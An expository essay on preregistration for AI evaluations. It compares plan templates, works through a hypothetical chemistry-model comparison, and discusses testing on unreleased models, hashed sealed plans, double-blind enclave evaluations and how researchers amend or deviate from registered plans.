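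The institute's stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, reduce the work left for the testing period and give reviewers enough time. It does not list preventing p-hacking as an aim, though settling the tasks and scoring early should reduce it. In 2024 the institute also hoped to eventually define which results would put a model above a dangerous-capability threshold.

### Where the templates differ

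| | Vaccaro's template | PREP-Eval | Institute's internal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Model, exact prompts, settings, grader, exclusions, main analysis | Purpose, success criteria, methods, analysis | Tasks, comparisons, scoring, analysis, elicitation protocol, form of the report |
| Left open | Exploratory analyses | Details that pilots may change, with a record of each change | Final prompts, tools and settings |
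| Who sees the plan | Anyone, through a registry such as OSF | The public or selected reviewers | Research directors and external advisers |
| Main purpose | Prevent undisclosed searching for a result | Plan, document and audit a project | Save time and control quality |

The sharpest disagreement is over prompts, mostly because the two groups ask different questions. Vaccaro's users usually want to know how a model behaves under stated conditions, so changing the prompt changes the experiment. The institute wants to know the most that a model can do, so it leaves the prompt open. This approach depends on a specific elicitation protocol. "Try prompts until performance stops improving" lets testers stop whenever they like. A more specific protocol sets a limit, such as "try 40 prompts and two sets of tools, then keep the best."

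Advice also differs on preregistration when time is short. Carro and colleagues consider PREP-Eval a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, while the institute preregisters because its timelines are short. Both positions make sense, because a long protocol takes days to prepare if a team starts planning when it receives the model, and planning beforehand saves that time.

Outsiders can learn the least from the institute's plans, because only its own directors and advisers are meant to read them. Such a plan can improve the work, but the public can't use it to check the results. A public registration can improve the work and let outsiders check it, provided the details of the test are safe to publish.

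According to the AI Security Institute, an international network of government institutes agrees that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. No single form suits every study, however. Carro and colleagues say that PREP-Eval is less suited to experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a separate checklist for such experiments, with its own preregistration stage and questions such as whom or what to randomize.

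### A complete plan for a small evaluation

The chemistry team from the earlier examples can combine the three approaches. Suppose that its current model is called Alder 4, that it is waiting for Alder 5, and that it keeps Lena's requirement of a four-point gain. Here is a full plan:

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to replace Alder 4 with Alder 5 in a tutoring program for first-year students. Alder 5 will cost more, and a gain of less than four percentage points would not justify the price. |
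| Claim | With the registered prompt, Alder 5's accuracy on short first-year chemistry questions is at least four points higher than Alder 4's. |
| Models | Alder 4, version 2026-03-10, and the first public version of Alder 5. The team will record the new model's exact identifier before the first run and test both models in the same week. |
| Questions | 1,600, drawn at random from a bank of 6,000 unpublished exam questions. Two chemists will check them before the test and replace faulty ones with others drawn at random. |
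| Runs | Three per question for each model, each in a new conversation, making 9,600 answers |
| Prompt | "Solve this chemistry problem. Put only your final answer on the last line." The question follows, with no examples or system instructions. |
| Settings | Temperature (the randomness setting) of 1, no tools, no more than 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer |
| Grader | Birch 2, version 2026-05-02, a model from another company. It compares the last line with the reference answer, using a prompt attached to the plan. |
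| Grader check | The chemists will mark one answer from each model to 400 random questions, without knowing which model wrote it. If their marks and the grader's give gains more than two points apart, the team will publish the scores but draw no conclusion. |
| Exclusions | Refusals, blank answers and answers cut off by the length limit count as wrong. After a server error, the team will retry up to three times. If it still has no answer, it will drop that question for both models. |
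| Primary measure | For each question, Alder 5's share of correct answers minus Alder 4's, averaged over all questions, with a 95% interval |
| Decision threshold | Replace Alder 4 only if the whole interval is at or above four points |
| Exploratory analysis | Scores by topic |
| Earlier runs | The team tried 20 prompts with Alder 4 on its old set of 500 questions and kept the one that scored highest. It also ran Alder 3 with that prompt to plan the sample size. |
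| Forecast | Ruth gives a 70% chance that Alder 5 will score above 75% on this test. |
| Attestation | Nobody on the team has used Alder 5 or given any of the 6,000 questions to any model. |

A 95% interval is a range around the measured gain. If the team repeated the test many times with new random questions, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true gain. Ruth's forecast now specifies a definite prompt.

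**Sample size.** The team wanted a margin of error of two points either way, half the gain that matters to it. The margin depends on how much the gain varies from question to question. When the team compared Alder 3 with Alder 4 on the old questions, running each question three times per model, the differences had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.40. An interval of 95% extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the calculation is:

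questions needed = (1.96 × 0.40 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,537

The team rounded this up to 1,600, which leaves 63 spare in case of server errors. It had already used the old set of 500 to choose the prompt, and that set would also have given a wider margin, of about 3.5 points.

Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra questions. Squaring the standard deviation gives a variance of 0.16. Suppose that 0.14 of this comes from lasting differences between questions and 0.02 from randomness in the three runs. Ten runs would lower the random part to 0.006. This would reduce the number of questions needed by fewer than 140, to about 1,400, and the team would have to collect 28,000 answers.

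With 1,600 questions, the team must measure a gain of about six points for the whole interval to be at or above four. If the true gain is eight points, the team has about a 98% chance of meeting this threshold, compared with about 61% with 500 questions. If the true gain is six points, the chance is only about 50%, even with 1,600 questions. Detecting a six-point gain reliably would require more questions or a less strict rule.

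**Possible outcomes.** The team also writes its conclusions in advance, much as the institute drafts its reports:

| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at or above 4 points | Alder 5 is better by enough to matter | Replace Alder 4 |
| Entirely above 0, extending from below 4 to 4 or more | Alder 5 is better, but perhaps not by enough | Keep Alder 4 |
| Entirely between 0 and 4 | Alder 5 is better, but not by enough | Keep Alder 4 |
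| Includes 0 and stays below 4 | The test found no clear gain, and a gain of four points is unlikely | Keep Alder 4 |
| Includes both 0 and 4 | The test was too imprecise to answer the question | Keep Alder 4 |
| Entirely below 0 | Alder 5 is worse on these questions | Keep Alder 4 |

Suppose Alder 4 scores 71% and Alder 5 scores 76%, with an interval of three to seven points for the gain. Ruth's forecast is correct. Lena's original sentence would have let her call Alder 5 better because the measured gain is five points. Under the full plan, the team keeps Alder 4 because the true gain may be only three points, which is below the four-point threshold. Lena could reasonably have registered the looser rule, but her original wording didn't say whether the threshold applied to the measured gain or the true one.

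The plan may also put Alder 5 at a disadvantage, because the team chose its prompt for working well with Alder 4. To address this, the team could use the institute's method and register a prompt search instead of a single prompt. It would try the same 20 prompts with each model on the old questions, then use each model's best prompt on the new questions. The claim would then be about how each model performs with a prompt chosen for it.

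### Preregistration without significance tests

Some researchers object that preregistration assumes research built around null hypotheses and p-values. Many AI evaluators want an estimate, such as how often a model succeeds, or a prediction of how it will perform on new tasks. Vaccaro answers that evaluators can register the quantity they want to estimate, how they will score predictions, or the threshold for a decision as easily as a significance test.

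The chemistry plan contains no p-value, although its threshold works much like a test of whether the gain exceeds four points. The team could drop the threshold and promise only to report the gain and its interval, and the plan would still fix the prompt, the questions, the grader and the treatment of refusals. A forecasting study could register the Brier score as its measure and list the questions it will use to calculate the score.

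Error bars cannot replace the plan because they usually reflect only the uncertainty from sampling the questions. In the earlier example, a model scored 71% or 78% depending on the rule for refusals, with 95% intervals of about 67% to 75% and 74% to 82%. Neither interval includes the other score, so a reader who saw only one result could not tell how much it depended on that rule.

### Registering a set of specifications

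Any single specification is somewhat arbitrary. If the chemistry team had worded its prompt differently, it might have measured a different gain, and registering the prompt doesn't make it more typical. Vaccaro accepts that no study can cover every reasonable combination of choices. But researchers can register a set of models, prompts and settings and a rule for combining the results, then report all the results.

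The rule for combining results across prompts can matter as much as the set of prompts. Suppose the chemistry team registers five prompts and measures gains of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1 points. The average is 6.6, and with a margin of error of two points, a rule based on the average would lead the team to replace Alder 4. If it had registered a rule that Alder 5 must meet the threshold with every prompt, the gain of 1 point would lead it to keep Alder 4. A team that chose the rule after seeing these results could justify either decision.

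Vaccaro suggests several ways to combine results:

- A **specification curve** shows every result in order of size, so readers can see how many support the claim.
- **Hierarchical pooling** uses a statistical model to estimate the overall effect and how much it varies between specifications.
- A **worst-case summary** reports the least favorable result.

The number of prompts and the rule for scoring across them should depend on the claim. The chemistry team controls the prompt in its tutoring program, so testing the one prompt it will use is enough. A claim that Alder 5 is better however students phrase their questions needs many prompts, and probably a worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score across them. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is the highest score, and the team should check that score on new questions.

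An unbalanced set of prompts can also skew the average. If four of the five prompts are versions of "think step by step", together they will count four times as much as the one plain prompt. The team could average within each type of prompt first and then across types. It must also account for using the same questions with every prompt, which it can do by averaging the five gains for each question and calculating the interval from those 1,600 averages.

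Testing five prompts with three runs each would take 48,000 answers. One run per prompt would take 16,000 and still give five answers per question from each model, so testing several prompts need not require many extra answers.

Researchers can still make a result look more robust than it is by registering five prompts that differ only in punctuation. Readers can spot this if the plan lists the prompts in full, but it is safer not to let the researchers choose the prompts. The AI Security Institute suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between AI systems and the kind of user a test is meant to simulate. The chemistry team could draw its prompts at random from its students' conversations with the tutoring program, and register the sampling method before looking at any prompts.

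## How readers can know that the plan came before the results

A registry's timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but someone may already have run the experiment by then. Readers usually have only the researchers' word for the date of the first result.

Medical registries give some idea of how often studies are registered late, because they ask for a trial's start date as well as its registration date. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that investigators had registered 99 of 439 trials (23%) at least 30 days after they began enrolling patients. In 67 of these, they could already have seen some data on the main outcome. Only one of the 99 published papers acknowledged the late registration. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, which examined COVID-19 trials,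 found 39 late registrations, 11 of them filed after the study was complete.

Those investigators at least reported start dates that showed the delay. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* searched the edit histories of 11,908 trials for changed start dates. In 235 trials (2.0%), the original entry showed a late registration and a later version showed a timely one. Investigators made most of these changes after the trial had ended. Some may have been honest corrections. The researchers had predicted a rate of 5%.

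Psychologists call the same trick PRARKing, or preregistering after the results are known. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that it will spread if journals reward preregistration with badges, and that it will be easy to hide. *How to Crack Pre-registration* describes a related abuse, in which a researcher repeats an experiment until it supports the registered hypothesis, then reports only the last attempt. Neither article measures how often these abuses happen.

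A psychologist who registers a study after collecting the data leaves traces, such as an ethics approval, recruitment messages and payments to participants. An AI evaluator may leave only a small bill and some logs on a model company's servers. Vaccaro recommends disclosing earlier runs, which helps when researchers are honest. Vaccaro adds that publishing raw outputs makes lying riskier, but a researcher can rerun the model after registration and publish the new outputs.

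### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah's remedy, published in June 2026, replaces the researchers' word with a public fact, a model's release date. It has four steps:

1. The researchers develop their prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They register the final procedure and a set of future models that will be eligible for the test.
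3. They wait for a company to release an eligible model.
4. They run the registered procedure on the first one released and report the result.

Nobody outside the company could have tried the procedure on that model before registering the procedure. The rule about the first release also matters, because researchers who could pick among later models might choose one that gave the result they wanted.

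The team tested this on two tasks in which it knew the right answer and a researcher might want a wrong one. In the first, a model read 100 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had capable language models, so AI had written none of them. In the second, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer calories in 50% of pairs, but a researcher promoting a diet program would want a higher figure.

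For each task, the team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings: a plain prompt, five other prompts, the plain prompt at two other randomness settings, and three versions that gave the model ten items at once. Some prompts were deliberately slanted. One described the second day as a follow-up at which healthier substitutions could mean fewer calories.

The experiment's main choices correspond to questions on the AsPredicted form:

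| AsPredicted question | Choice in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Data already collected | The reviews, the diaries and results from older models existed; the model for the final test did not |
| Key outcome | Share of reviews labeled "AI", or of diary pairs labeled "Day 2" |
| Conditions | 11 configurations for each task |
| Analysis | A p-hack succeeds if the share reaches 3% for reviews or 53% for diaries |
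| Exclusions | Rerun an invalid answer once, then drop it; reject a model if more than half its answers are invalid |
| Sample | 100 items per task, on the first eligible model released |
| Anything else | Which models are eligible |

The last row takes the most thought in a plan of this kind. The team accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It excluded small versions and specialized models, such as those for coding. If companies released two eligible models at once, the one listed first on OpenRouter would count.

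### How often the p-hack failed on the next model

The study covered 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, 14 before the team registered its plan and six after. For most of them, the team could only ask whether a configuration that gave the wanted answer on one model would have worked on the next, if a researcher had found and registered it at the time.

The team summarized the answers as a mitigation rate:

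mitigation rate = successful p-hacks that fail on the next model / successful p-hacks that have a next model to try

If the next model gave no usable answers with that configuration, the comparison moved on to the one after it.

| Task | Successful p-hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

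The team also followed its own protocol. The newest model before registration was GPT 5.4, and seven p-hacks worked on it, one with reviews and six with diaries. The first eligible model released afterwards was xAI's Grok 4.20, and six of the seven p-hacks failed on it.

A cunning researcher could register the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more under both strategies. It was at least 50% when the team analyzed each company's models separately, though some companies had released only a few models.

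To test whether the safeguard also hid real effects, the team created some by resampling the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% of them, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. It then checked how often an effect detected on one model appeared again on the next. For comparison, it retested the same model on newly resampled diaries. The two detection rates were similar, and their confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size. Changing models therefore did not clearly cause more missed effects, at least with a threshold as low as 53%.

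Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days. Researchers who accept models from a single company would wait longer.

### Differences between models, or noise?

The diary result looks less impressive when compared with chance. A model with no bias, choosing either day with equal probability in each of the 100 pairs, would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of such tests. A "p-hack" in this task can therefore be just a slightly lucky draw, which usually does not repeat.

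If every result were a fresh set of coin tosses, a configuration that reached 53% on one model would fall below 53% on the next 69% of the time. We would then expect about 30 failures among the 44 p-hacks, and the team observed 32. The models reached 53% a little less often than coin tosses would, in 44 of 184 usable results, or 24%. If every result had that chance of reaching 53%, the expected mitigation rate would be 76%. The reported 72.7% falls between the two expected rates, so noise could account for all of it.

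In the registered run, five of the six diary p-hacks failed on Grok 4.20. If each had an even chance of failing, at least five would fail about 40% of the time, so the run does not settle the matter.

A stricter threshold would have made the test more informative. Keeping the false-positive rate below 5% with 100 coin tosses requires a threshold of 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached it, both from a model that gave no valid answer for some of the diaries. The experiment contains almost no strong diary p-hacks, so it can't show how well the protocol stops them.

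The review task gives better evidence that models differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it read them ten at a time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the next model, read the same reviews in the same way and labeled none. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. But 14 of the 23 review p-hacks involved only three or four mislabeled reviews, so one or two answers could decide whether a p-hack counted as stopped. Some p-hacks also persisted across models. Reading ten reviews at a time met the threshold on three models in a row, the last of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

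The protocol is still useful. Researchers who chose among the 11 configurations after seeing the diary results could have reached 53% on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. Those who had committed to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded 27% of the time. The improvement comes from fixing the configuration in advance, as any honest preregistration does. Waiting for a newer model is not enough alone, because researchers could still choose a configuration after seeing the results. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked.

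New diaries might have given as much statistical protection as a new model. The team could check this by retesting the same model on new samples with a true rate of 50%, but its published comparison starts at 55%. A new model still gives readers better evidence that the plan came before the results. Researchers can secretly test an existing model on new diaries before registering, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and anyone can look up its release date.

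### Questions the protocol cannot answer

The protocol suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. The number of calories in a food diary does not depend on which model reads it, so an honestly obtained finding should hold when researchers use a different model. If the study is about the model itself, switching models changes the research question.

The protocol also cannot help with a question about one existing model. Evaluators can't substitute the next model released when a government institute has to decide whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon, or when a company wants to know whether the chatbot it already sells gives bad medical advice. They can reserve new questions for the final test, but readers must trust that they didn't use those questions earlier.

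The chemistry team registered its plan before Alder 5 came out, so its claim not to have tested Alder 5 is easy to believe. The timing doesn't support the same claim about Alder 4, which the team had already been using. A team that had secretly tried the new questions on Alder 4 could have kept only the ones it got wrong, which would inflate the measured gain.

A developer's staff and invited outside testers can use a model before its release. If they write the plan, a date before the release doesn't show that the plan came before the results. The plan would have to predate their access to the model.

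Researchers could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. With 20 plans and a 5% false-positive rate, they would have the same 64% chance of a spurious success as someone running 20 independent tests. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the registries to limit it. According to Data Colada, the blog of AsPredicted's founders, AsPredicted flags plans that are too similar to one another. It also links plans for similar studies filed within days of each other, so a reader who opens one can find the rest. OSF eventually makes embargoed plans public. Someone who spreads plans over several registries and accounts could probably still avoid detection.

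### Committing to a secret plan

Public plans create a different problem for evaluators of dangerous capabilities. A plan that lists questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. Even harmless questions lose their value if a developer trains a model on them, deliberately or by accident when scraping the web. But if the evaluators keep the plan to themselves until they have the results, nobody else can tell when they wrote it.

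A cryptographic hash solves this part of the problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The most common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string, or to find two texts with the same string.

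Suppose a tester decides to call a model dangerous if it solves at least 12 of 40 virology tasks. The tester writes this rule in a file with the tasks, computes the file's hash and publishes only those 64 characters. After the test, the tester can keep the tasks from the public by showing the file only to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the auditor knows that the tester had fixed the tasks and the threshold of 12 by the date of publication.

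The tester must make the file hard to guess. If it contained only the sentence "the threshold is 12 of 40", a developer could replace the 12 with every number from 0 to 40, hash each version and see which one matched. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and keeping the string secret until the audit.

The tester can also hash parts of the plan separately. For example, a public plan might state the threshold, scoring rule and model in plain words and include only a hash of the questions. Readers could then check the conclusion against the rule, while a trusted auditor checks the questions.

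### PRML, a small working version

PRML, an open format introduced in 2026, applies this idea to AI evaluations. The user fills in a short file with nine fields, including the metric, the threshold, a hash of the dataset and the random seed. PRML's software, falsify, puts the file into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash. An outside authority can then sign the hash together with the time, and the user can also enter the hash in a public log. With the sealed option, the user publishes the hash and the timestamps but not the file.

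In the project's example, a model must reach an accuracy of 0.85. The hash of the file that sets this threshold begins 9cb2a71b. The model scores 0.934, and the software reports a pass. If someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 0.80, the hash begins 77559d46 instead, and the software reports that the file has been tampered with. It does this even though 0.934 is above both thresholds, because it checks only whether the file has changed.

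In October 2026 the project used PRML in its own test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. It fixed and timestamped six pass thresholds before the main run, then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them and 4 did not. The timestamp alone could not rule out that the project had chosen the thresholds to fit the results, but the misses make this less likely.

PRML's documentation warns that a receipt does not show that the run came after the timestamp, that the reported score is true, or that the threshold was sensible. A researcher can run a test at noon, see a score of 0.934, file a threshold of 0.85 at one o'clock and receive a valid receipt. In a funding request on Manifund, PRML's developer calls the missing connection between a plan and a particular run the main technical gap and asks for $13,000 to work on it.

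A sealed plan also makes selective reporting harder to notice. Someone could publish hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the plan whose threshold the result met. Outsiders could not tell what the other nine hashes represented, and a registry cannot flag similar plans it cannot read. An evaluator can reduce this suspicion by announcing in advance that there is only one plan, publishing its hash, and naming the person who will eventually see the plan.

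PRML is also young and nearly unused. It has versions in four programming languages, which produce identical hashes on a shared set of test cases. The developer explains in a second funding appeal, Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, that one person wrote all four, although the falsify page calls them independent. The appeal seeks $6,000 for an outsider to try to break the system, including by making one sealed commitment match two different plans. The developer worries that the system could pass the review and still have no other users.

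An assurance firm told the developer that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. This is a good objection to the idea of separate proof that the plan came first, and the developer accepts that such proof may be needed in fewer cases than expected. The firm's plan may be enough when only the client needs convincing, but it doesn't help outsiders who never see it.

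If by February 1, 2027 no organization requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, no paid project has closed, and no other evaluation tool has built in PRML as an option, the developer will only maintain the software. The appeal originally gave a deadline of December 1, 2026 and a narrower criterion, and the developer published the change as a correction.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

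Hashes hide a plan from the public, but if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives the questions when the evaluator tests it. The evaluator could ask for a copy of the model instead, but developers rarely share a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because the weights are expensive to produce and easy to steal.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to avoid this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety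 Institute ran a second test, using its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both tests used a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company operating it cannot read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
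2. The processor computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the chip. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, each through an encrypted connection.
4. Both sides review the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
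5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should receive them.

In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers. An earlier pilot in 2024, run by Anthropic and the UK's institute, had nothing secret to protect because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated both pilots.

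The secrecy in the 2026 pilot was good but incomplete. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model and wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code was too difficult to replace with approved functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. These compromises are reasonable for a pilot, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would want a different company to run the machine.

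In medicine, "double-blind" means that neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug, which keeps their expectations from influencing the outcome. DeepMind's kind of blinding keeps the questions out of the model's training, so that the model can't score higher by having already seen them.

Preregistration addresses a different threat, that evaluators may choose their methods or what to report after seeing the results. An evaluator in a double-blind test could still run three sets of prompts and report one, change the marking rule after reading the answers, or decide afterwards what score counts as safe. Trask and colleagues do not describe a pass mark or analysis plan fixed in advance, and they publish no scores. Preregistration does not prevent a test from using questions that the developer has already seen.

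The two could work well together, though nobody appears to have tried it. If the model is unreleased and only the evaluator has the questions, neither the developer nor the evaluator can run the test alone. The first results must then come from the enclave session, so a plan timestamped before the session must have come before the results. The enclave's signed record could also show which code had run, which would supply much of the link between plan and run that PRML lacks. The pilot could not have proved that the plan came first, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already publicly available and an evaluator could have tried the prompts on it beforehand, though this would have shown them to Google.

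Such a test would take far more work than filing a form. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. That effort may be worthwhile when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. For the chemistry team, a public plan filed before Alder 5 comes out is enough.

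## Which changes to a registered plan are allowed

Researchers may change a registered plan, but how far readers should trust the findings depends on whether anyone had already seen the results that the change affects. If nobody had, and the researchers record the change with a date, it is an amendment, and the new plan limits their choices as well as the old one did. Any other change is a deviation, including one that researchers made early but never recorded, because readers can't check when they made it.

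Suppose the chemistry team realizes a week before Alder 5 comes out that the registered limit of 4,000 tokens will cut off long calculations. If the team files a change to 8,000 then, the change is an amendment. If it raises the limit after seeing Alder 5 run out of tokens on 90 questions, the same change is a deviation. It may still be the right decision, but the team now knows which model it helps.

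In their guide to reporting deviations, the psychologists Willroth and Atherton (2024) divide the timing of changes into five stages: before data collection, during it, after it but before the researchers open the data, after they open the data but before they know the result of the planned analysis, and after they know that result. The risk of bias rises with each stage.

A team can also know roughly what a result will be before seeing it. *Multi-Stage Registration*, a proposal for registering a project one stage at a time, therefore uses a stricter test. Researchers should register the final version of a confirmatory analysis before they have enough information to predict its outcome reliably. If the chemistry team has scored 800 of its 1,600 questions, it can predict the average of the other 800 to within a few points. A change to the decision threshold at that point is a deviation, even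 if the team files it before the second half of the test.

### What the registries permit

| System | What authors can do after filing | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Edit the entry, even after the trial ends | Every earlier version |
| OSF | Update their answers, with a reason | Old and new versions, with dates |
| PsychArchives, a psychology archive | File a new version before they have access to the data | Old and new versions, with dates |
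| AsPredicted | File a separate new plan | Whichever plans the authors release |
| American Economic Association's registry | Edit the entry and add an amended analysis plan | Earlier versions |
| Registered report | Ask the journal's editor | The changes, as reported in the final paper |

Of these, only registered reports put an outsider in charge of changes. Under the usual rules, authors must consult the editor before they change the procedure. The editor can approve a small change, but a large one normally requires a new Stage 1 review.

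According to its help page *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)*, OSF restricts updates to unexpected anomalies and events outside the authors' control, and asks authors to describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on the study. The Center for Open Science's webinar *Preregistration Essentials* is more permissive, and its reasons to update include deciding to add analyses and learning about a better one. Under the process described in *Updating Registrations*, the study's own administrators approve the update, so nobody else checks whether they had already seen the results.

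OSF also can't replace files that authors attached to the original plan. *Registration Files* advises them to register the new files separately and link the two registrations. AI evaluators will probably face this limit, since prompts and question lists are often too long for a form and must be attached as files.

One of OSF's examples of an update is doubtful. In it, researchers replace their planned statistical test with a more conservative one because their data do not meet the planned test's assumptions. They have clearly opened the data by then, and they may know what result the planned test would give. Willroth and Atherton would allow an update only if the researchers don't know that result. PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* sets an earlier and clearer cutoff. Researchers can file a new version until they have access to the data, and after that they report deviations when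 they submit the paper.

Economists tend to accept changes as long as researchers disclose them. *Change Possibilities After a Pre-Registration*, a guide from the German economics library ZBW, says it is unrealistic to expect researchers to make every tiny decision in advance.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Most preregistered studies in psychology seem to deviate from their plans. In a 2021 paper, Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Willroth and Atherton report that 25 of the 27 departed from their plans. Nine of those 25 disclosed none of their deviations, and most of the others disclosed only some. When Claesen's team asked why, authors said that reviewers had suggested the change, the plan contained a typo, or the detail had seemed too trivial to mention.

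The 93% rate is less alarming than it looks, because it includes both harmless slips and changed hypotheses. The low rate of disclosure is the larger problem, because readers can't tell the two apart without comparing the plan with the paper. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (2024), a study of 300 papers led by Olmo van den Akker, found that plans and papers differed mainly on data collection, statistical models and exclusions. Researchers stuck more closely to their registered definitions of what they would measure.

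Disclosing a deviation may hurt a paper less than its authors expect. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors to rate how a deviation would affect their opinion of a paper, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Deviations that authors reported and explained averaged 3.3, slightly above neutral, while those that reviewers had to discover averaged 1.3. The analysis included only 34 of the 170 editors approached, and editors who answer a survey about preregistration probably care about it more than most. The same editors estimated that they check a paper against its plan about 65% of the time, so a hidden deviation has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

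Medical researchers have studied outcome switching, in which a paper reports different outcomes from those the investigators registered. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For 58 of the 67 trials, the published report left out registered outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. Many editors and investigators were dismissive, although all five journals had endorsed reporting standards that require authors to explain such changes. In a wider review from 2015, the main outcome had changed in nearly a third of trials.

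The best-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. Its protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. After a first look at the data, the investigators added 19 more outcomes. The drug did better than the placebo on four of these, and for years the manufacturer used the trial to market it for children and teenagers. Without the protocol, readers of the published paper could not have discovered that the 19 outcomes were added later.

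### When a deviation is justified

Willroth and Atherton would first ask whether the researchers had any choice. If a questionnaire was never handed out, for example, the researchers have no answers to analyze. If they did have a choice, Willroth and Atherton would then ask whether the change clearly improves the study, for example by replacing a planned analysis that does not match the research question. When a change is a matter of taste, such as a reviewer's preference for another statistical method, the researchers should keep the planned analysis as the main one and add the alternative beside it. Other changes, such as loosening the significance threshold, have no good defense.

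Willroth and Atherton also provide a table for papers, with one row per deviation. Authors copy the original wording, describe what they did instead, give the reason and the timing, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part of the table covers steps the plan did not mention. Willroth and Atherton set no limit on the number of deviations, but they think authors who made many data-dependent changes should not apply for a preregistration badge, though those authors should still disclose that a plan existed.

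In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens judges each deviation by what it does to the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose the claim as wrong if it was wrong. Lakens discusses five situations:

- an unforeseen event
- a mistake in the plan
- missing information in the plan
- data that violate an assumption nobody had tested
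- evidence against a background assumption on which the test relied

A deviation from the plan can make a test less severe, as when researchers drop the outcome that failed. It can also make a test more severe, or make the conclusion more valid even if the test becomes less severe. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), an essay on a philosophy of statistics blog, agrees with Lakens in basing the case for preregistration on test severity.

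Critics of this approach object that if researchers may deviate from the plan whenever the data seem to call for it, nobody can calculate how severe the test was. Suppose researchers look for a reason to switch analyses only when the planned one finds nothing. If the second analysis were an independent test, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to nearly 10%, and readers would not know that the researchers would have kept the planned analysis if it had found an effect. The objection is correct about changes that depend on the data, but it does not apply to amendments. It is also much weaker against a paper that reports the planned analysis alongside the new one, because the planned result keeps its original error rate. Authors should report both whenever they can still run the original analysis.

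### Planning for changes in an AI evaluation

Evaluators can avoid many deviations by registering a rule for when and how the plan will change, since a change that follows the rule is part of the plan. In Vaccaro's example, a team runs a pilot and adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20%, or takes harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. This rule doesn't specify what to do if a second pilot also falls below 20%, or if one model scores 15% and another 95%. A team could also register a limit of two adjustments and require that every model receive the same questions.

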